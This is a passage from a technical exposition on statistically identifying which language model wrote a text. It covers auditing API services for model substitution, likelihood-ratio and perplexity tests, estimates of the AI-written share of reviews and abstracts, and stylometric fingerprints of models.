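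The median power of 77.4%, at an average of 10 outputs per prompt, comes from simulations in which Mistral and Llama models continued snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. The alterations were watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and storing the model's parameters at lower precision. The test had much less power when precision fell only from 32 to 16 bits, a change that providers commonly treat as harmless.

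In another experiment, Gao and colleagues used the test to compare outputs from pairs of models, drawn from a set of 13. The test had 100% power except between Llama models. It distinguished the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials, and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 in 76%. Models from the same family were generally closer to each other than models of the same size from different families.

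In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services with tests at the 1% level. They flagged a service only if its outputs differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's release, and only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected equality. They acknowledge that this caution may have reduced the test's power. The 11 flagged services included all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. Llama 3.1 8B from Fireworks passed when it continued Wikipedia articles but failed on programming tasks and chat requests, so the outcome depended on the prompts.

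Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was a distance of 0.03 from Meta's release, as far as Llama 3 8B is from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But a large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. On programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

### Audits since 2024

Those results come from services and models that are now more than two years old. Researchers have since repeated the test on newer ones and found some of its weak points.

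*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the position-by-position test to compare three small models with copies of themselves on a different graphics processor. At the 5% level, the test should have rejected about 5% of the time, but it rejected in 14.2%, 13.8% and 8.4% of trials. Either the change of hardware altered the outputs slightly or the p-values were somewhat too small. The test also rejected a Mistral model served by Hugging Face every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each output, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21.1%. A word-count test would not have had this problem, since the missing space does not change the counts.

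Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one output per prompt from the service. It ranks that output among 100 outputs from a trusted copy of the model by how predictable the tokens are, then checks whether the ranks are spread evenly over many prompts. In most of their experiments it was more powerful than the position-by-position test. It requires the model's own probabilities, so it works only for models whose parameters are public.

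Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They applied Model Equality Testing to three commercial resellers, using questions from four benchmarks, and it rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. To check the test's reliability, they also ran it on six services they had built, three that served the advertised model and three that served a different one. It raised false alarms in 4.67% of the cases where the model was the advertised one and missed 18.67% of the swaps.

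A rejection does not identify its cause, as tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro at three resellers show. A separate method, which recognizes models by their answers to selected questions, identified the model correctly at all three. Model Equality Testing found no difference at any of them on competition mathematics but rejected one on graduate-level science questions. That reseller may have run the right model with different settings. Zhang and colleagues write that a rejection shows only that a service does not reproduce the official one, and that a pass does not certify the service.

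Several newer methods use answers that are a single token or a choice from a short list. Identical answers are then frequent, so the ordinary multinomial test works well. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the fact that models asked for something random favor particular answers, which differ from model to model. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts at which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model then breaks the tie. For hourly checks of a service over a year, their method reached an accuracy score of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 to reach 0.88.

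These methods also work on current models. Miao and colleagues tested 240 swaps among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. With 250 requests per audit, they clearly separated nearly all swapped models from honest services, even when the swap was within one family. For four of the models, they estimated that an audit costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents. But the more sensitive a test is, the more easily a changed system prompt triggers it. *AgentProv* instead compares which of several equivalent tools a model calls, because a system prompt is expected to change the wording of an answer more than the choice of tool.

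Repeated checks need a different kind of statistic because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the service hasn't changed. A tester can multiply the e-values from successive checks and stop at any time. If the tester raises an alarm when the product passes 20, the chance that an unchanged service ever triggers it is at most 5%.

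Official services also change, so even a trusted reference goes out of date. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested whether resellers deliver the reasoning effort that customers pay for, meaning how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The official services behaved differently on four dates about two weeks apart, even though the model, prompts and settings stayed the same. A reference corpus from an earlier month could therefore make an honest reseller look dishonest. The study's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on data from other dates.

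## From a test result to naming a model

Rejecting the equality hypothesis rules out one source. To name a source, a tester has to compare the questioned texts with every candidate and needs a rule for when several candidates fit or none does.

### Testing each candidate in turn

The tester first scores the questioned text against each candidate's reference corpus, using DELVE, Higher Criticism or another measure of distance. These scores are hard to interpret by themselves because real texts do not follow the multinomial model, and even a candidate's own texts lie some distance from its corpus. Kipnis therefore compares the questioned text's score with the scores of texts known to be the candidate's. He scores each known text against the rest of the corpus, because a corpus that included the text would look too similar to it.

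The rank of the questioned text among these known texts gives a p-value. If the corpus has 199 texts and 9 of them score at least as high as the questioned text, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.05, where the added ones count the questioned text itself. Kipnis's printed formula leaves out the one in the numerator, so a text that scores higher than every known text gets a p-value of zero. With the one included, a small corpus can't give a small p-value. The smallest valid p-value from Madison's 14 undisputed essays is 1/15, or 0.067, so a 5% test could never rule Madison out, however little a text resembled his writing. With an AI model, the tester can generate 999 texts and reach 0.001.

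The known texts should match the questioned text in length and prompts. Differences in topic raise the scores of long texts more than those of short ones, so if the known texts are much longer than the questioned one, their scores will tend to be higher and a wrong candidate will pass too easily. For a batch of 20 questioned essays, the tester should score batches of 20 essays from the candidate.

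In his study of *The Federalist*, Kipnis assigned each essay to the candidate with the larger p-value. This rule always names a candidate, so it suits only a closed set. In an open set, the tester can discard every candidate with a p-value below 5% and answer "none of these" if no candidate remains. When the true source is among the candidates, that answer is wrong at most 5% of the time, however many candidates there are, because it requires the test to reject the true source. This guarantee requires that the true source wrote its reference texts under the same conditions as the questioned text, so a hidden system prompt can invalidate it.

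### Why a surviving candidate may be the wrong one

If the test fails to reject a candidate, that candidate may be the source, or there may be too little text to rule it out. Suppose there are 34 candidates, and each of the 33 wrong ones differs from the true source as much as models A and B differ in the running example. With 10,000 questioned words and 10,000 reference words per candidate, the test has 41% power. It would fail to reject about 59% of the wrong candidates, or 19 or 20 models, and usually the true source as well.

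Longer reference corpora leave fewer candidate models. With unlimited reference text, the test's power rises to 88% and about four wrong candidates remain. If both samples grow together, the tester needs about 25,000 words in each to expect fewer than one wrong candidate to remain, and about 33,000 for a 95% chance of ruling them all out.

The tester should report every candidate that survives the test, not just the one with the largest p-value. The true source's p-value is as likely to be 0.1 as 0.9, so a wrong candidate can easily have a larger one. A model that the tester never included might also have survived.

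### Choosing between two known models

Choosing the better of two known candidates takes far less text than testing whether either one fits. In the running example, an equality test on a 1,000-word text has less than 10% power, even with an unlimited reference corpus. But suppose the tester knows both models' word frequencies exactly. Each word that model A favors has a probability of 0.00011 under A and 0.00009 under B, so each occurrence multiplies the likelihood ratio for A over B by 11/9. Each word that B favors divides it by 11/9. If k of the 1,000 words are ones that A favors, the ratio is

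$$L=\left(\frac{11}{9}\right)^{k-(1000-k)}=\left(\frac{11}{9}\right)^{2k-1000}.$$

A text by A contains 550 such words on average, which gives a ratio of (11/9)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million to 1. The ratio favors A whenever k is above 500. This is the same cutoff as in the earlier example, where the tester knows which words A favors, so the test picks the wrong model less than 0.1% of the time. When the frequencies are known, no other test does better at the same false-positive rate.

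*Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (Gerber and Polyanskiy, 2022) explains why the two problems differ so much. The distance from a text to a reference corpus depends partly on how often words repeat within the text. A 1,000-word text in the running example has about 50 matching pairs of words, give or take 7. That random variation is 3.5 times as large as the true squared distance between A and B, so the text's distance to either model is very uncertain. But the same pairs count toward both distances, so they cancel when the tester subtracts one distance from the other. Gerber and Polyanskiy note that an older method, Gutman's test, is wasteful because it compares the text with one candidate's sample and ignores the other's.

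Their theory measures the difference between sources by the total variation distance, d, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in word frequency. In the running example, d is 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, a tester who knows both sets of frequencies needs 1/d² questioned words, or 100, regardless of vocabulary size. If the vocabulary has no very common words, an equality test needs √p/d², or 10,000, where p is the vocabulary size.

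In practice, the tester has to learn the frequencies from reference text. Gerber and Polyanskiy proved that the length of the questioned text multiplied by the length of each reference corpus must reach about p/d⁴, which is 100 million in the running example. With the shortest workable text, about 100 words, the tester therefore needs about a million reference words from each model. That is enough to estimate the models' frequencies to within the distance that separates them, and no method avoids this requirement. A questioned text ten times as long needs a tenth as much reference text, down to a minimum of about 10,000 words per model.

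The table applies this to a questioned text of 1,000 words. The tester names the model whose reference corpus is closer to the text in squared distance. The figures come from calculations for the running example, not from experiments.

| Reference words from each model | Chance of naming the wrong model | Power of a 5% equality test against the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9% |
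| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Frequencies known exactly | under 0.1% | 9% |

In the first row, a text by A forms on average 1,010 matching pairs with A's corpus and 990 with B's. Chance shifts this gap of 20 by about 45. With a million reference words, the gap grows to 2,000, while the chance variation grows only to about 800.

Physicists searching for the Higgs boson faced the same problem. They could simulate particle collisions with and without the particle, but could not write down the probability of a given result. They trained a classifier on the simulations, measured the share of real collisions it labeled "Higgs", and compared that share with a threshold. A tester can likewise train a classifier on text generated by two models, and Gerber and Polyanskiy report that this approach can also be close to optimal.

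If the reference text was written for the wrong prompts, collecting more of it does not help. The statistician Peter Huber proposed a safeguard that limits how much any single word can change the likelihood ratio. It works if the estimated frequencies of both models are within d/3 of the true ones, or about 0.033 in the running example. That requirement is strict. In the earlier example of one model that writes about two topics, a reference corpus with an even mix of topics is 0.05 away from a batch with a 60–40 mix.

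Like Mosteller and Wallace's method, a likelihood ratio points to one of the candidates even when neither wrote the text. Suppose a third source uses all 10,000 words equally often. Its 1,000-word texts contain about 500 of A's favored words, give or take 16, and about half of these texts give a ratio of more than 80 to 1 for either A or B. The tester can catch this by ranking k, the text's count of A's favored words, among the counts for known texts from each model. Nearly all of A's texts have a k between 518 and 582, and nearly all of B's between 418 and 482, so a k of 500 is unusual for both. But a third model that uses A's favored words 55% of the time would pass this check, even if its other habits were completely different. An equality test could detect those other habits, but only with much more text. A short text can therefore be enough to identify a model from a list of known ones,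 but is seldom enough to show that the true source is on the list.

### Tests that use a model's own probabilities

If a model's parameters are public, the tester can use the probability the model assigns to each token in the text instead of estimating word frequencies. *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* (Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests based on these probabilities. Both take a text, a prompt and one or more models, and calculate the text's log-perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the tokens high probabilities.

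The first test decides between two groups of known models, such as those a company allows and those it forbids. It picks the group containing the model with the lowest log-perplexity. With one model in each group, this is the likelihood ratio again, but computed over the whole sequence of tokens, so it also uses word order. Radvand and colleagues proved that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, if the models' predictions differ by some minimum amount on average. Their bounds don't give an error rate for any particular text, because they contain constants with no stated values. They also state that the errors stay exponentially small if the minimum difference shrinks like one over the square root of the text length. The printed bounds do not support this, because for small differences the exponent depends on the square of the difference, so it would stay constant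 as the text gets longer.

Radvand and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen3 each continue 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, then tested each model against the other three. The test wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to the model being tested. In most cases it missed none of that model's own texts, but it missed 14% of Llama 3's news continuations and 10% of its Wikipedia ones.

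The second test addresses the open-set problem of deciding whether model A or something else wrote a text. It compares the text's log-perplexity under A with the average expected if A had chosen each token, and attributes the text to A if the two are close. The null hypothesis is that A did not write the text, the reverse of the equality hypothesis, because Radvand and colleagues want a suspect to be presumed innocent until proven guilty. The false-positive guarantee requires that text from any other source differ in log-perplexity under A from A's own text. Another model whose text is just as predictable under A as A's own would violate this assumption, and the test would attribute its text to A.

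The second test detected between 72% and 100% of the texts by three open models, with human writing as the alternative and a false-positive rate of 1%. The lowest figure was for Wikipedia-style text from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Both tests need the suspected model's probabilities. If a company keeps its model private, the tester has to substitute another model. Radvand and colleagues used a small Falcon model to score about six million texts from 11 other models, including GPT-4, on the assumption that AI models resemble one another more than they resemble people. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected 82.5% of the AI texts, and 48.6% after an attacker swapped words for synonyms. The theorems do not cover this use, and a positive result no longer identifies which model wrote the text. It shows only that the text is more predictable than human writing usually is.

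In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test whether a human wrote a text, without trying to name the model if not. They collected more than 370,000 human texts from before ChatGPT's release, in eight domains such as medicine, news and user reviews. They had GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok rewrite, expand or summarize such texts, and trained a language model to give the AI versions higher scores. To test a new text, they rank its score among those of the human texts, which is the same rank calibration as before with human writers as the only candidate.

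The guarantee covers only false positives, and only for writing like the human texts in the collection. Scores vary so much between domains that users have to say which domain their text belongs to. If they don't know, the system reports the largest of the eight p-values. On the same kinds of text, the 5% test flagged between 0.7% and 6.7% of human texts, depending on the domain, and at least 93% of AI texts. On an outside collection with texts by GPT-4, it still flagged 5% of human texts, but its power fell to 78%, and was 45% at the 1% level.

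### Why many accusations can be wrong

Many accusations can be wrong even when a test's false-positive rate is low. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and a test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The test flags 80 of the AI essays and 45 of the 900 human ones, so 36% of the 125 accusations are false.

Zhou and colleagues' measurements on the outside collection give almost the same result. At the 5% level, the test would flag 78 AI essays and 45 human ones, so 37% of the accusations would be wrong. At the 1% level, where it flagged 0.7% of the human texts, it would flag 45 AI essays and about 6 human ones. Only 12% of the accusations would be wrong, but the test would miss more than half of the AI essays.

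Suppose that, before testing, 34 models are equally likely to have written a text, and the text turns out to be 80 times as probable under model A as under each of the other 33. The odds that A wrote it are then 80 to 33, so the probability is only about 71%.

A tester can reduce false accusations by requiring two flagged essays from the same student. If the errors were independent, and students who used AI did so both times, the test would flag both essays for 64 AI users and only about 2 other students. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a person's writing habits carry over from one essay to the next. Radvand and colleagues cite a finding that detectors marked English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written in 48% to 76% of attempts. If a test wrongly flagged one essay by such a student, it would probably flag the second too.

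### Estimating the AI share of a collection

A tester who cannot tell which accusations are wrong can still work out how many essays AI wrote. In the example, the test flags 12.5% of all essays. It would flag 5% if AI had written none of them and 80% if AI had written all of them. The AI share is therefore (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%, which matches the true share.

The hard part is knowing how often the test flags human writing and how often it misses AI writing. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues used a classifier based on words and word pairs to check written statements to the UK Parliament (*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, 2026). It flagged at least one paragraph in 2.35% of the statements from 2021, all of them false positives because ChatGPT did not yet exist. In the first four months of 2026 it flagged 15.45%. If the false-positive rate has not changed,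 AI helped to write at least 13% of the 2026 statements, and more if the classifier missed some. None of the flagged texts disclosed AI use.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimate the share without classifying any text. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and in 2.8% of the sentences in a collection. The AI share is then (2.8 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 20%, although nobody can tell which sentences AI wrote. Their method combines many words in this way. It treats each sentence as coming from a person with probability 1 − α and from a model with probability α, and chooses the α that maximizes

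$$\mathcal L(\alpha)=\sum_i\log\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha\,Q(x_i)\big].$$

P(x_i) is the probability of the words in sentence i under human frequencies, and Q(x_i) is their probability under AI frequencies. Liang and colleagues use only adjectives, which gave steadier results than other kinds of words, and record whether each one occurs in a sentence. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that each of its adjectives occurs and that every other adjective does not.

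The two sets of frequencies came from peer reviews written for machine-learning conferences before ChatGPT and from reviews of the same papers written by an AI model. On mixtures of human and AI reviews with a known AI share of up to 25%, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, while the best method that classified individual texts was off by as much as 11.2. When ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimated AI share barely rose.

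The estimated share of sentences in ICLR conference reviews that AI had written or substantially changed rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% for the 2024 conference. The highest estimate was 16.9%, for EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Reviews for *Nature* journals showed no significant change. These figures include full reviews that a chatbot wrote from a reviewer's outline, so they do not show that reviewers left the judging to AI.

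The method depends on the AI reference texts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) report in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two research teams applied mixture methods to the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024, using different prompts and models, and estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%. *Beyond Via* (2026) extends the method to several models at once. Suppose model C uses one word five times as often as people do, model D uses a second word three times as often, and each model uses the other word as often as people do. If the first word appears in a collection 1.8 times as often as in human writing and the second 1.2 times as often, C wrote 20% of the collection and D wrote 10%. This estimates each model's share of a whole collection, but it works only if the models' habits differ and the list includes every model in use.

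Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the share of AI-assisted biomedical abstracts without using AI reference texts. They start from 379 words that became more common in these abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and extend the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain each word without AI. By December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with a predicted 33%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, AI must have helped with at least (50 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 25%, of all abstracts. They then count abstracts that contain any word from a set, choosing the set that gives the highest lower bound. If nearly all AI-assisted abstracts contain at least one word from the set, this bound is close to the true share. In simulations, the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true share.

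An estimated 89% of complete papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI assistance somewhere in the text. This figure cannot be compared directly with the estimate from Liang and colleagues, which is a share of sentences. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The main weakness is the prediction for human writing. People may pick up words from chatbots, which would make the estimate too high, or avoid those words, which would make it too low. In a publisher's survey from mid-2025, more than 70% of researchers said they used AI for writing assistance, which gives the estimate some independent support.

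Some researchers have applied the mixture method to single texts, where it loses its main advantage. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, estimated α for individual papers and reviews and counted a text as AI-assisted if α exceeded 15%. In the latest ICLR conference they covered, 3.31% of papers and 26.65% of reviews passed this cutoff. Their AI frequencies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they may have missed text by other models. A 15% cutoff also risks counting human texts as AI-assisted. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of research funded by Japanese grants, the average estimate was 0.888 for AI texts and 0.149 for human ones. Estimates are steadier for full papers, which have many more sentences than abstracts, but short reviews don't have this advantage.

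The estimated share is still useful for judging single texts, because it supplies the base rate. If AI helped with 89% of 1,000 papers, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 712 AI-assisted papers and about 6 others, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be wrong. But 178 of the roughly 280 unflagged papers would also be AI-assisted, and probably more, since lightly edited papers are harder to detect.

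## What word frequencies reveal about current models

The running example assumes 10% differences. In the main studies of how real models differ, researchers train classifiers instead of running equality tests. They collect texts from several known models, train a classifier on some of the texts, labeled by source, and measure how often it correctly identifies the source of the rest. They then compare that percentage with chance, which is 20% for five equally likely models.

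### Five chat systems

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all since replaced by newer versions. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained a neural network on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. The network correctly identified the model behind 97.1% of the test responses.

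Removing punctuation, formatting and other special characters from the responses lowered the classifier's accuracy to 95.1%. A classifier trained on responses whose words had also been shuffled into random order, which preserves only the word counts, was still right 88.9% of the time. Shuffling the letters as well lowered the accuracy to 39.1%. Word counts alone therefore identify the source of almost nine in ten responses, but the error rate is more than twice as high as when the words are in their original order.

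A much simpler classifier, logistic regression, reached 85.5%. It learns a weight for each feature and adds up the weights of the features in a text. The features included pairs of adjacent words as well as single words, so the result does not come from single-word counts alone. The phrases with the largest weights were often transitions, including "such as", "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

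Claude also used the common words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four systems. DELVE should detect this difference easily because its score depends mostly on such words. Layout may explain part of the difference, since lists of short phrases need few articles and conjunctions.

Some of the evidence disappears when people reuse a response. The classifier was right about half the time from the first token alone, because ChatGPT often opened with "Certainly" and Claude with a reference to the prompt. A student who pastes a response into an essay would probably delete that opening.

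Sun and colleagues also measured the word overlap between two responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.66 for two responses from the same system and 0.50 for responses from different systems. The score also falls when the responses differ in length. A 150-word response and a 300-word response cannot score above 0.67, even if the longer one contains every word of the shorter one. Claude's responses tended to be shorter than ChatGPT's, so the difference in length probably explains some of the gap.

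### Eight families and the effect of rewriting

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) compared one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered 799 prompts, and no prompt appeared in both the training and the test data. A logistic regression that used words, pairs of words and runs of three to five characters identified the correct model 80.1% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. A second classifier used only response length, headings, lists, punctuation and repeated phrases.

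They then removed more and more of the visible clues and had a language model rewrite the responses.

| Version of the responses | Word and character patterns | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1% | 52.4% |
| Without the opening and closing words | 76.3% | 48.8% |
| Also without formatting | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| Also in lowercase, without punctuation | 67.8% | 25.6% |
| One third of the sentences rewritten | 74.4% | 50.9% |
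| Fully rewritten | 68.2% | 48.1% |
| Fully rewritten, in lowercase, without formatting or punctuation | 53.9% | 23.1% |

Removing formatting and punctuation eliminates nearly all layout clues. Word and character patterns are less affected, and even in the last row they identify the source more than four times as often as chance. That accuracy depends on having enough text. With all the features combined, accuracy was about 50% to 56% on full responses, but only 22% on 50-word excerpts from the beginning of a response and 27% on those from the end.

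Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the models' responses and then trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarizing. They conclude that meaning matters more than exact wording. The experiment does not quite show this, because a paraphrase or translation also keeps the names, the numbers, the order of the points and roughly the length. It does show that a text carries the same information about its source in several forms, so a classifier can still use one when rewriting removes another.

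The new classifiers learned from texts rewritten in the same way as the test texts, but someone running a word-frequency test usually has only original outputs for reference. Rewritten text mixes the word frequencies of two models, so a test for equal frequencies may reject the true source.

### Models from the same family

Models from the same family are much harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8% of the time when distinguishing four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, against 25% by chance. When distinguishing two sizes at a time, where chance is 50%, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%.

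Modarres and colleagues compared four Llama models in pairs. Accuracy in telling two models apart by word and character patterns ranged from 59.0%, for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, to 69.0%, for the 70-billion-parameter version and Llama 4 Maverick. After full rewriting, accuracy for the two Llama 3.1 models fell to 53.1%, barely above guessing.

Three of the tested pairs each consisted of a larger model, the teacher, and a smaller one, the student, that had learned from it. Accuracy was 71.2% for a Llama pair and 69.8% for a Gemma pair, but 99.1% for a Mistral pair. Layout alone separated the Mistral pair 99.3% of the time, so the student's answers must have been laid out very differently from the teacher's.

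Changing how a model samples its words matters less. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five temperatures a single model had used, and it was right 37.9% of the time, against 20% by chance.

### Methods that need no training

Literary scholars have their own measure of the distance between texts, Burrows's Delta, which the scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. It uses only the most common words in a collection, often the top 100. For each word, the tester calculates how many standard deviations a text's frequency lies above or below the collection's average. Delta is the average absolute difference between two texts on these scores:

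$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|z_j(A)-z_j(B)\right|,\qquad z_j(A)=\frac{f_j(A)-m_j}{s_j}.$$

Here f_j(A) is the frequency of word j in text A, m_j and s_j are the average and standard deviation of that frequency across the collection, and n is the number of words.

Suppose "the" averages 60 uses per thousand words with a standard deviation of 5, and two texts use it 65 and 55 times per thousand. Their z-scores are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. If "upon" averages 1 use per thousand with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the texts use it at rates of 1.5 and 1, their z-scores differ by 1. Delta is the mean of these two differences, 1.5. In the raw squared distance that DELVE starts from, "the" would count 400 times as much as "upon".

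Delta does not correct for text length. Under Zipf's law, the hundredth most common word makes up about 0.1% of a text, so it appears 0.3 times on average in a 300-word story. Most of that word's contribution to Delta is therefore due to chance.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*), applied Delta to short stories. People recruited online wrote 250 of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80, and Llama 3 70B wrote 50. Every story continued one of two prompts about a person who falls in love with an artificial human. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, and GPT-4's was tighter than GPT-3.5's. The human stories spread more widely, and a few GPT-3.5 stories fell among them.

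The charts compare many people with single models, so they cannot show whether one person's stories vary more than one model's. O'Sullivan nevertheless reads the wide human spread as a sign of individual creativity. The article gives no error rate. With only two prompts, the 100 most common words may include some that belong to the plot, such as "human" or "love". O'Sullivan warns against using such methods as the sole basis for accusing a student, because students' writing changes with the task, their skills and the help they receive.

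Another way to avoid training is to ask a language model to classify the text. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs*, using 582 abstracts by 15 statisticians. (One of the researchers, Ke, also helped to develop DELVE.) GPT-4o-mini wrote an abstract for each title and revised each original. Five models then classified one abstract at a time as human-written or machine-written, without seeing reference texts.

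On the newly written abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong 21.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 28.6%. The other three models almost always answered "human" and were wrong about half the time. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, could not recognize its own abstracts. On the revised abstracts, the lowest error rate was 40.5%. The paper also ranks the models by similarity, but the ranking measures how often their verdicts agreed, so it gives no evidence about word frequencies.

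### New subjects and newer versions

A classifier's accuracy usually falls when the test texts differ from its training texts. Ko and colleagues' system, ATLAS, became less accurate on later model versions. They also tested it on new subjects and compared it with the method of Sun and colleagues. The texts were about 90 to 220 words long and came from five model families. The training texts were news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews. The new subjects were patents and posts for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, written under a different system prompt.

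| Method | Familiar conditions | New subjects | Later versions | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| Method of Sun and colleagues | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |

Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Both methods handle new subjects far better than new model versions, so an up-to-date reference corpus matters more than one that covers every subject. ATLAS adapts a copy of an open model to each model family's texts, then checks which copy best predicts the questioned text, token by token. It also limits the influence of any single token, much as Huber's safeguard does for single words. That limit alone raised accuracy on later versions by about 4.6 percentage points.

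How well a text's source can be identified also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on the words, layout and meaning of responses to three sets of prompts, then tested it on a fourth. It was right for 95.3% of the responses that gave arguments or advice, 87.8% of the creative ones and 84.7% of the explanations, but only 39.4% of the summaries of supplied notes and 35.9% of the rewrites of a given passage. These last two tasks leave a model little freedom in choosing its words, so such texts carry less evidence about their source.

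High accuracy can also come from how researchers collected the texts. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without web search), Grok and Perplexity to questions about products and companies. A classifier using runs of two to four characters in the first 800 characters of an answer identified the system 97.8% of the time, compared with 31.5% for always guessing the most common system. Using only 24 formatting statistics gave an accuracy of 95.8%.

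The next test used answers from a different set-up, in which every system searched the web and many prompts asked for sources. The classifier attributed none of Grok's 120 answers to Grok. An equality test with a reference corpus from the first set-up would probably also have rejected Grok as the source.

### Where the differences come from

Models learn from different data, so their word frequencies should differ. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested how much of the difference remains when models learn from the same data. They used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as chat assistants. For each comparison, they trained a logistic regression on single-token counts, which ignore order, and a neural network on the full text.

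One study began with six public model families of about 7 billion parameters each, trained by different companies on different data. Token counts scored 49.2% at identifying which model wrote a text. Some of the most useful tokens came from how a developer had cleaned its data. For example, the Japanese model Sarashina2 often produced "XXXX", which masks personal details such as phone numbers.

Suzuki and colleagues also trained their own models, all on the same 100 billion tokens. Models of three different sizes were harder to tell apart than the six families. They next trained three models that were identical except for the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Token counts still identified the right model 44.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The table compares these results with those of Sun and colleagues, whose figures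 in the middle column come from shuffled words.

| Candidates | Chance | Word or token counts only | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat systems (Sun) | 20% | 88.9% | 97.1% |
| Four smaller chat models (Sun) | 25% | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| Base versions of the same four models (Sun) | 25% | 68.3% | 87.3% |
| Six base model families (Suzuki) | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |
| Three sizes, same training data (Suzuki) | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
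| Three random seeds, same size and data (Suzuki) | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |

For the three seeds, token counts work almost as well as the full text, so nearly all of the detectable difference lies in how often the models use each token. Suzuki and colleagues trace most of this difference to the order of the training data, since changing only the starting parameters gave 38.0%. The differences shrank as training increased from 10 billion to a trillion tokens, but the researchers doubt that developers could remove them completely, because real models seldom share every other training condition.

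Chat training seems to add distinctive habits. The chat versions of the four smaller models were much easier to identify than the base versions, although the two groups answered different prompts. Sun and colleagues tested this more directly by training the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could distinguish the two models 96.5% of the time before this training and 59.8% afterward. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier distinguished the copies 98.9% of the time.

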